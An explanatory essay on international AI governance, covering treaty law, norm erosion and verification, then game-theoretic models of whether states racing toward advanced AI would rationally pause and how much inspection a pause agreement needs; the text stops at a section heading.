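# When international AI governance weakens, stays reactive or becomes binding

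## What it means for AI rules between states to weaken, react or bind

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that states use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used beyond their own borders. Most of it is recent and voluntary. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the twenty-eight nations at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to commission a shared scientific report (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). The United Nations has since added a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of these measures requires a government to limit the AI systems its companies train.

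Governments could let their cooperation on AI decay. They could leave it roughly as it is until an accident, an attack or an alarming deployment forces them to act. Or they could accept legal duties and let others check their compliance. The choice matters most for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) because the harms people fear from it, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, would cross national borders.

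### Regimes, treaties and declarations

Political scientists call the arrangement that governs one issue between states a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition: the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge. In an AI regime, the principle might be that an untested frontier model endangers people everywhere, and the norm might be that governments have a duty to warn each other about such models. A rule would set how early the warning must come, and a procedure might have a committee decide which models count. A regime stays the same when its rules and procedures change, but becomes a different regime when its norms change. Susan Strange, in the same volume, argued that the concept is misleading because such arrangements give way as soon as bargaining power or national interests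 shift. If she was right, an AI treaty would do little more than record the interests of its strongest parties.

A regime may contain treaties, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as written instruments, governed by international law, through which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. When governments finish negotiating a treaty on AI, they adopt the text, which settles its wording, and then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, as important ones normally do, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but it does oblige the state not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the interval between signing and ratifying gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. States that did not sign can often join later by accession,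 which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, and only for the states that have consented.

Some treaties enter into force only if a certain category of state is among those consenting, and this requirement would matter a good deal for AI. An AI treaty that required only that any twenty states consent could enter into force without the countries whose companies train frontier models. If the treaty instead named those countries as required parties, each of them could veto its entry into force.

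A political declaration skips these stages. Governments use it to announce aims or make commitments without taking on a legal duty, so it is quick to conclude and easy to leave. A text's title is not a reliable guide to whether it is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment sets out aspirations. A text's status depends on the parties' intention, which drafters signal through their choice of words. The United States told the International Law Commission (the UN body that works on codifying international law) that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. Most other states do much the same, so the verbs in a new AI text are worth checking first.

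### Binding and verified are separate properties

A rule is binding when it creates a duty under international law for the states that have formally accepted it, whether or not anyone enforces it. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. An agreement can be binding without verification, or have verification without being binding, though people often confuse the two.

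The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no formal verification arrangements. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, still credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. Without inspections, though, outsiders have little way to tell how far that record reflects compliance. More than fifty years on, the parties are still at an early stage of fixing this. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a working group was negotiating the wording on what future discussions of verification might cover. The group had five working days left in its mandate, and an Italian ambassador warned that without agreement in December the process risked "imploding".

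The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the opposite combination. The US State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was an unsigned set of political commitments whose success would depend on "extensive verification measures" and the threat of renewed sanctions (Weybrecht, 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*). A Security Council resolution made some of the terms binding, but the deal itself was not, and Weybrecht pointed out that the next president could lawfully repudiate it. President Trump did so in 2018. A treaty might not have survived either, since arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal.

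*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a finer scale. It rates international rules on obligation (whether they are legally binding), precision (whether they define the required conduct) and delegation (whether third parties interpret and apply them), and stresses that each can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Treaties can also provide for verification without much delegation. US–Soviet arms control treaties rate low on delegation because the two powers checked on each other directly. None of the three ratings measures how much a rule demands, so a binding AI treaty could require almost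 nothing of the states that join it.

### How an observer could tell the paths apart

Krasner argues that a regime is weakening when its parts become less consistent with each other, or when what states do becomes less consistent with its rules. His example is the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies or send spies under diplomatic cover weaken the regime, but by doing so secretly they concede that the norm still holds. Iran's government challenged the norm openly when it backed the seizure of American diplomats.

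Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, explain how to recognize norm erosion, the loss of force of a shared expectation. A single violation need not weaken a norm, and may even strengthen it if other states condemn the act. Erosion sets in when breaches become widespread and states stop describing them as breaches. They expect this mostly where the dispute has moved from how a norm applies to whether states should obey it at all. For example, a government that claims its new model falls below an agreed reporting threshold is disputing how the norm applies, but one that claims no country owes another any warning about its models is challenging the norm itself and puts it at risk. Observers may still disagree about whether a norm is eroding. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in their review *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that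 some scholars look at a norm's legal character and others at compliance or at what states profess, which has often led to competing conclusions.

The other form of weakening is isolationism, in which a state turns from shared rules to national control, for instance by restricting exports or leaving joint bodies. On January 7, 2026, the US State Department announced withdrawal from 66 international organisations that it judged redundant, mismanaged or contrary to US interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Most were UN-related bodies working on issues such as climate, labour and migration, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats*. The withdrawal is therefore evidence of a general isolationist stance, but only weak evidence about AI.

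The two forms can occur separately. A state could quit every AI forum and still hold its companies to the testing standards it once endorsed abroad. Every government could also keep attending the summits but sign a vaguer text each year.

Reactive governance, unlike the other paths, is defined by timing, because states make the rules only after a harm, shock or deployment has forced the issue. Such rules may well be binding, so an observer has to record both a rule's legal form and whether serious negotiations began before or after the event that prompted them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects AI governance to combine the two paths, with durable governance emerging only once a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. That is a judgement about present politics, and no AI crisis has yet tested it.

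| Sign | Isolationism | Norm erosion | Reactive governance | Binding and verified rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States leave joint bodies | Attendance may hold while signatures fall | Participation jumps after an event | States that ratify, including those with frontier AI |
| What they must do | Obey national rules only | Less than the last text asked, in looser words | Whatever might have prevented the last harm | Precise legal duties |
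| Who checks | Each state, for its own purposes | Nobody, or companies report on themselves | Few before the event, perhaps a new body after it | Inspectors, instruments or rivals' intelligence services |
| What follows a breach | Retaliation outside any shared procedure | Silence, or denial that the rule applies | Improvised measures, then new rules | A known procedure, such as consultation or sanctions |

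Real cases won't fit neatly into one column. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would belong in the last column for its legal duties but in a different one for its checks on compliance.

### The conditions that people expect to matter

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), looking across past successes and failures of arms control, sort the causes into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, and feasibility, the social and political factors that help or hinder control. The literature on AI works with a longer list. Seven conditions come up most often, each with its own mechanism:

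- Race dynamics push each competitor to move faster and take more risk, because it expects a rival to gain from any delay.
- Great-power relations matter because states that care chiefly about their lead over each other see little value in a rule that helps both equally, and Krasner held that regimes have no place in such contests.
- Shared belief in the danger makes governments willing to bear costs for protection, and without it they cannot agree on what a rule is for.
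- The ability to verify reassures each side that the other is not cheating, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which checks that prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.
- Shocks raise the political price of doing nothing, at least while the memory is fresh.
- Domestic politics limits what leaders can promise, as when President Obama, lacking support in Congress for changing the law, settled for a political commitment with Iran.
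- Existing institutions spare states the cost of building new ones, though Klein and Patrick note that overlapping bodies also let a dissatisfied state take its business to a friendlier forum.

Researchers disagree even about the direction of some of these effects. In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage argues that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps responds that the long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives is more dangerous, because states misjudge one another during it, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think competition could itself produce rules. They argue that the leading states and firms share an interest in keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian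 AI, and might form a kind of cartel to enforce the distinction. A shock could also have opposite effects, leading governments to negotiate or leading each to tighten its own controls.

### Why the United States, China and compute carry so much weight

Any limit on frontier AI depends on the United States and China, because a treaty without them would leave most frontier development untouched. Chatham House puts China's AI investment at a projected $98 billion for 2025 and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but together the two countries outspend the rest of the world. According to Chatham House, each also has a reason to refuse limits. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wishes and gains little from binding itself to other countries, while China cannot accept outside access to confidential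 model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a scenario in which NATO members and China sign an agreement and the states outside it have far less capability. In Finke's view, the danger falls on all of humanity, not only on the countries that build the systems, so the signatories would then press the others to join. Smaller states have less influence over the initial agreement. Many depend on American or Chinese technology and, in Chatham House's view, put access to it ahead of strict rules.

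An agreement to limit AI development also needs a measurable quantity to limit, and most proposals would limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Trained models and algorithms are hard to count because people can copy a model's file or explain a better algorithm in conversation. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain that depends heavily on Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Industry estimates cited by Chatham House put the biggest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, and construction on that scale is difficult to hide.

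Inspectors can observe computing hardware without learning what it is being used for. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, whereas finding out what a data centre's chips are computing might require them to see algorithms and training data that a rival would value highly. A fixed ceiling on compute also becomes less restrictive over time, as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips.

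### No verified AI regime to study

No states have yet made a verified agreement on frontier AI, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence about whether one would succeed. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty but has no international inspectors, and the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China did not create an inspection system.

Formal models can show exactly what follows from a given set of payoffs, but researchers have to choose those payoffs. Statistics on past treaties rest on real behaviour, though they mostly concern weapons that cannot be copied like software, and states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. The histories of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are detailed, but there are few of them. Although AI diplomacy concerns the right technology, its record covers only a few years and consists largely of voluntary texts. A laboratory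 test may establish that a monitoring device works, but not whether China or the United States would let a rival install it. Exercises and surveys ask such questions of people who do not have to live with the result.

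## When restraint serves a state's own interest in models of an AI race

Critics of a treaty on frontier AI often accept that everyone would be safer if everyone slowed down, but argue that each state would still do better for itself by racing, so no promise to slow down could last. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test this argument. A modeller assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, then looks for stable outcomes, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

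### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call a choice like confessing "dominant" because it is best whatever the other player does.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a scale of payoffs to set out the case for an AI race, then argues against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field.) A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing therefore gains a state one point if its rival holds back and two if its rival races. Both states race and get 2 points each, although each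 would have got 3 if both had held back. A government that accepts this reasoning should try to slow its competitors and avoid rules that slow its own developers, which leads towards isolationism.

The trust game differs in one ranking. In this game, racing is so dangerous to the racer itself that each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Each state then does best to match what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

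The purpose of a treaty depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party wants to cheat even a partner that complies, so the treaty has to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards. In a trust game, no party wants to cheat a partner it expects to comply, so the treaty has to make that expectation reasonable. If pausing were each state's best choice whatever the others did, states would pause without a treaty.

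### A worked example

The numbers in this simplified example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or pause. Pausing means developing the technology slowly enough to make it completely safe, so one state still develops it first even if both pause. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe, in which each state loses C. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If only one state races, it has an 80% chance of winning, and if both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.

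Take a contest in which the winner gets everything (W = 1), so that a safe loss is worth 0:

- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If only one races, the chance of no catastrophe is 85%. The racer expects 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15C = 0.68 − 0.15C. The other state expects 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15C = 0.17 − 0.15C.
- If both race, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Each expects 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C = 0.36125 − 0.2775C.

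If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice when 0.68 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below 0.18 / 0.15 = 1.2. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 0.36125 − 0.2775C is more than 0.17 − 0.15C, so C must be below 0.19125 / 0.1275 = 1.5.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 1.35 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
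| Pause | Race | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Race | Race | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.19 |

C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe loss, which is worth 0. When C is below 1.2, racing is dominant and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.2 and 1.5, they are in a trust game, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 1.5, pausing is dominant. At the first threshold, the gap in value between a catastrophe and a safe loss is only slightly larger than the gap between a safe loss and victory.

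Halving the winner's advantage to W = 0.5 makes a safe loss worth 0.5. Two pausing states then each expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A lone racer expects 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C, which is better only if C is below 0.015 / 0.15 = 0.1. Against a racing rival, racing yields 0.7225 × 0.75 − 0.2775C and pausing yields 0.85 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) − 0.15C, so racing is better only if C is below 0.031875 / 0.1275 = 0.25. The thresholds have fallen from 1.2 and 1.5 to 0.1 and 0.25, so if second place is tolerable, even a modest catastrophe makes racing the worse choice.

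Within the trust range, pausing is a state's better choice only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. With W = 1, the minimum likelihood is 81% at C = 1.25, 46% at C = 1.35 and 15% at C = 1.45. Two governments could therefore agree on every payoff and still race because one of them was slightly too doubtful that the other would pause.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a fuller version of this game. Their subject is a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing it until there is scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The model has four variables:

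- The capability gap is the lead of the stronger state (the frontrunner) over the weaker one (the laggard).
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1, as in the worked example.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states and may exceed the value of winning.
- Uncertainty, written σ, determines how reliably an advantage in capability or speed turns into victory.

In the model, each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15% risk if that state wins. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. Each combination of the variables puts the two states in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so harmful that neither gains by racing. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to race. The Trust world is the trust game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses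 because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake the frontrunner.

The appendix contains the formulas for the boundaries. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1. It will pause even against a racing rival if C is at least (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1. For two equal states, where q is 0.5, these work out as follows:

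| Setting | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, as in the worked example. More uncertainty (σ) also lowers them, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less. A lone racer wins about 82% of the time at σ = 0.1 but only 68% at σ = 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in the formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects the contest.

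When one state is ahead, it will pause at a lower C than the laggard will. Suppose the frontrunner would win an even contest 88% of the time, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The frontrunner will then pause whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will not pause, even if the frontrunner does, until C reaches about 3.6. At C = 2 they are in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard does not. A treaty between unequal powers would therefore have to offer the weaker one something more than safety.

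The trust range is much wider here than in the worked example (1.6 to 8.9 instead of 1.2 to 1.5), although a lone racer's odds are nearly the same, because in this model only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A state that joins a race already under way raises the total risk only from about 12% to 15%, since its rival would probably have won anyway. In the worked example both racers are dangerous, and joining raises the risk from 15% to almost 28%. The width of the range therefore depends heavily on whether a country that comes second can still lose control of its own AI. Roussel and colleagues list the assumption that it cannot as a limitation, since a losing state might carry on developing.

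### What rivals know about each other

The first formal model of such a race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gave much less reason to hope for restraint. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model assumes that a disaster is at worst as bad as losing to an enemy, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow it to be worse, which makes the Trust world possible.

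*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model that compares teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. The researchers who made the comparison were surprised to find that information increases the risk. The intuition is that a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows how much it could gain by being a little less cautious. If this held generally, openness between governments would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

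The effect of a transparency measure seems to depend on what it reveals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. This fits the moratorium model, where states have more reason to race when luck plays a smaller part in the outcome.

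Results differ more across models for states that are far behind. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the moratorium model, a laggard that is far behind is the hardest state to persuade because, although its chance of winning is small, its racing also adds little danger.

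### A race that both sides expect to end badly

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even a sufficiently terrible catastrophe need not restrain a rational state, contrary to all the models so far. The paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, models the last stage of a race, when either of two states could deploy AGI. The system has a value V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and the state that did not deploy gets a share S of the value. Otherwise, both states suffer a catastrophic loss D.

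The state that deploys (the leader) expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. A state deploys if leading is better than following. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions and cancels out, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D. But deployment is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

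Suppose that I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10. A state deploys once V exceeds 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. At V = 6, the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each would rather lead and expect −3 than follow and expect −5. Raising D to 100 leaves the first threshold at 2 and moves the second to 102, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of V in which states act against their own interest.

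This conclusion holds only if ruin hurts both states equally and is equally likely whoever deploys. The follower's share must also be small, because the first threshold rises as S grows and goes to infinity when the two states split the value evenly. The most questionable condition is that each state must assume its rival will deploy if it does not. If both states can wait, the choice at V = 6 is between −3 and 0, and a state that trusts its rival will wait. Tan acknowledges the contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Their states choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model acceleration is already the default. On this view, an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer governments delay it.

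Tan is also pessimistic about reactive governance, arguing that a disaster short of extinction would not stop the race because the prize for winning would be just as large afterwards. That follows if nothing else changes, but a disaster might well change what leaders believe about the odds of safety or their rival's willingness to stop.

The proposed remedies change the payoffs. In the numerical example, a credible promise to give the follower about 45% of the value would raise the deployment threshold from 2 to 22, the level at which deployment benefits the two states combined. Tan suggests that a treaty could do this through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the gains. But the model assumes that the winner gains complete dominance, and such a winner would have little reason to honour the clause.

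*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests that restraint can depend heavily on whether rivals are able to stop together. It models two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both. Each can stop and keep the profits from what it has already built. If the risk is low relative to the gains, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low enough, disaster is certain, even if both firms are rational.

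In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and the model has the same three ranges of risk as the worked example. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria at intermediate risk, and only restraint is an equilibrium at high risk. The authors think both models might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

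### Does the danger turn the race into a trust game?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, but argues that they favor restraint. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. They add that a system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that the sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would also make control hardest. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. On this argument, each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected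 the other to.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Their printed table swaps the two payoffs for the mixed case, but from the text they clearly mean 2 for the lone defector and 0 for the lone cooperator. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. Even far from perfect verification could then be good enough, provided mutual cooperation really is this much better than mutual defection.

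Whether it is that wide is harder to establish. Katzke and Futerman adopt a version of realism (the view that states care above all about survival) in which human extinction and falling under an enemy's total control are both worst-case outcomes. If the two are equally bad, then C is 0 in the worked example with W = 1, and racing is dominant at a 15% risk. With those payoffs, the game becomes a trust game only if the chance that a state's race ends in disaster is above 37.5%, and pausing becomes dominant above 60%. Katzke and Futerman add the risks of war and domestic takeover to the risk of losing control, which makes a figure of that size easier to reach, but they do not estimate the total. Their argument is strongest for a leader who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat.

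Leaders may also not believe in the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. In the worked example, a leader who thinks the risk is 1% has a dominant reason to race at any C below about 29. The paper quotes President Trump's public position, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman's argument does not apply to a government that believes in the prize but not the danger.

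Others accept that the danger exists but expect to avoid it themselves. In a hypothetical example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance and loss of control are equally bad, racing carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%, so the United States races. It would stop if an agreement lowered its estimate of the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

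Tan calls the extra incentive in such cases the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference between the two sides' chances of safe deployment. In the earlier numerical example, a state that puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40% gains a premium of 10 × 0.1 = 1. That cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy a system of any positive value. When a state believes it is more likely than its rival to deploy safely, a greater fear of catastrophe makes it race harder. Both governments can believe this about themselves at once, though at most one can be right.

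Other arguments for speed don't depend on fear of a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the arguments that AGI could bring large gains in health and wealth that are better had sooner, and that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. They reply that speed still makes several independent kinds of catastrophe more likely, and that the winner's advantage is probably smaller than advocates suppose. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres first.

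At that stage of their argument, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and set mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is correct in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Restraint can be the better choice only if cooperation brings benefits of its own, as they go on to argue, or if a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They think restraint does have this effect, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

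### Which results depend on the assumptions

Nobody can measure C, so the exact thresholds rest on assumed payoffs. The effect of the winner's advantage is more robust, because a smaller advantage favours restraint in the worked example, in the moratorium model and, through prize-sharing, in Tan's model. A higher cost of catastrophe favours restraint only where a state's own decision changes the risk, and it has no effect in Tan's basic model.

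Most of these results also treat each state as a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American government faces elections every four years, which may reward policies that harm the country in the long run. A president who would get the credit for winning and leave office before any catastrophe has a larger W and a smaller C than the nation does. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more than two competing states would leave less room for a moratorium.

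Companies add a race inside each country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Much of the racing in the model comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Removing that incentive first would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% under a lower assumption about the danger. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them. The figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but the mechanism matters for treaties because a state that decided to pause would first have to bind its own companies.

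People also take risks that a model might not predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option, even when the game's private risk was highest. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide, but it gives some reason to doubt that a danger large enough to stop a perfectly rational player would also stop a government that thought it was losing.

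## How much monitoring an agreement needs in models of cheating

An agreement between states in a prisoner's dilemma can last only if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the other side's response would hurt the cheater enough. Game theorists study this as an inspection problem.

### The basic condition

Suppose a state gets 10 from keeping an agreement, 14 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and 4 if inspectors catch it and the agreement collapses. Cheating could gain it 4 or lose it 6. If p is the chance of timely detection, inspection deters cheating when p × 6 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, so p must be above 40%. At 50%, cheating is worth an average of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, less than the 10 from complying, while at 30% it is worth 11.

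Inspectors can therefore miss most cheats and still deter cheating, provided the loss from being caught is large compared with the gain from cheating. But they have to find the breach early enough for a response to matter. A state's response window is the time it has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

### A leader, a follower and the time between them

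*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this window for a pause in frontier AI between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances by doing its own research, at a speed that depends on its compute, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (10.6% in the main example), so it slows as the follower gets closer.

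For this reason, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. This is twice the original lead when diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start, and equal to the lead when there is no diffusion.

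Gan's main example sets the catch-up time at 12 months. The figures for the lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan infers the share of progress that diffusion must supply from these judgements rather than measuring it.

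During a pause in the model, both countries stop improving their systems but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must discover the breach and restart before the follower reaches the level at which the leader paused. The leader's time to discover the breach is therefore the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time. The main example assumes that restarting takes no time.

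### What deterrence costs and what each side would pay

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing the technology costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
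- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that advances without an answer from its rival gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A side that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race (1.0 instead of 2.5). The inspection condition therefore requires the chance of timely detection to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

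In the model, discoveries occur at random. If monitoring would produce an average of m discoveries a month during a breach, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 / w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the discovery rate needed.

Cost also limits how much monitoring the countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and would refuse an agreement whose monitoring cost more than that. Gan sets the price at 27 per unit of m, so the most either would accept is 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, inspectors could still deter a breach, but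 both countries would rather race than pay for them.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

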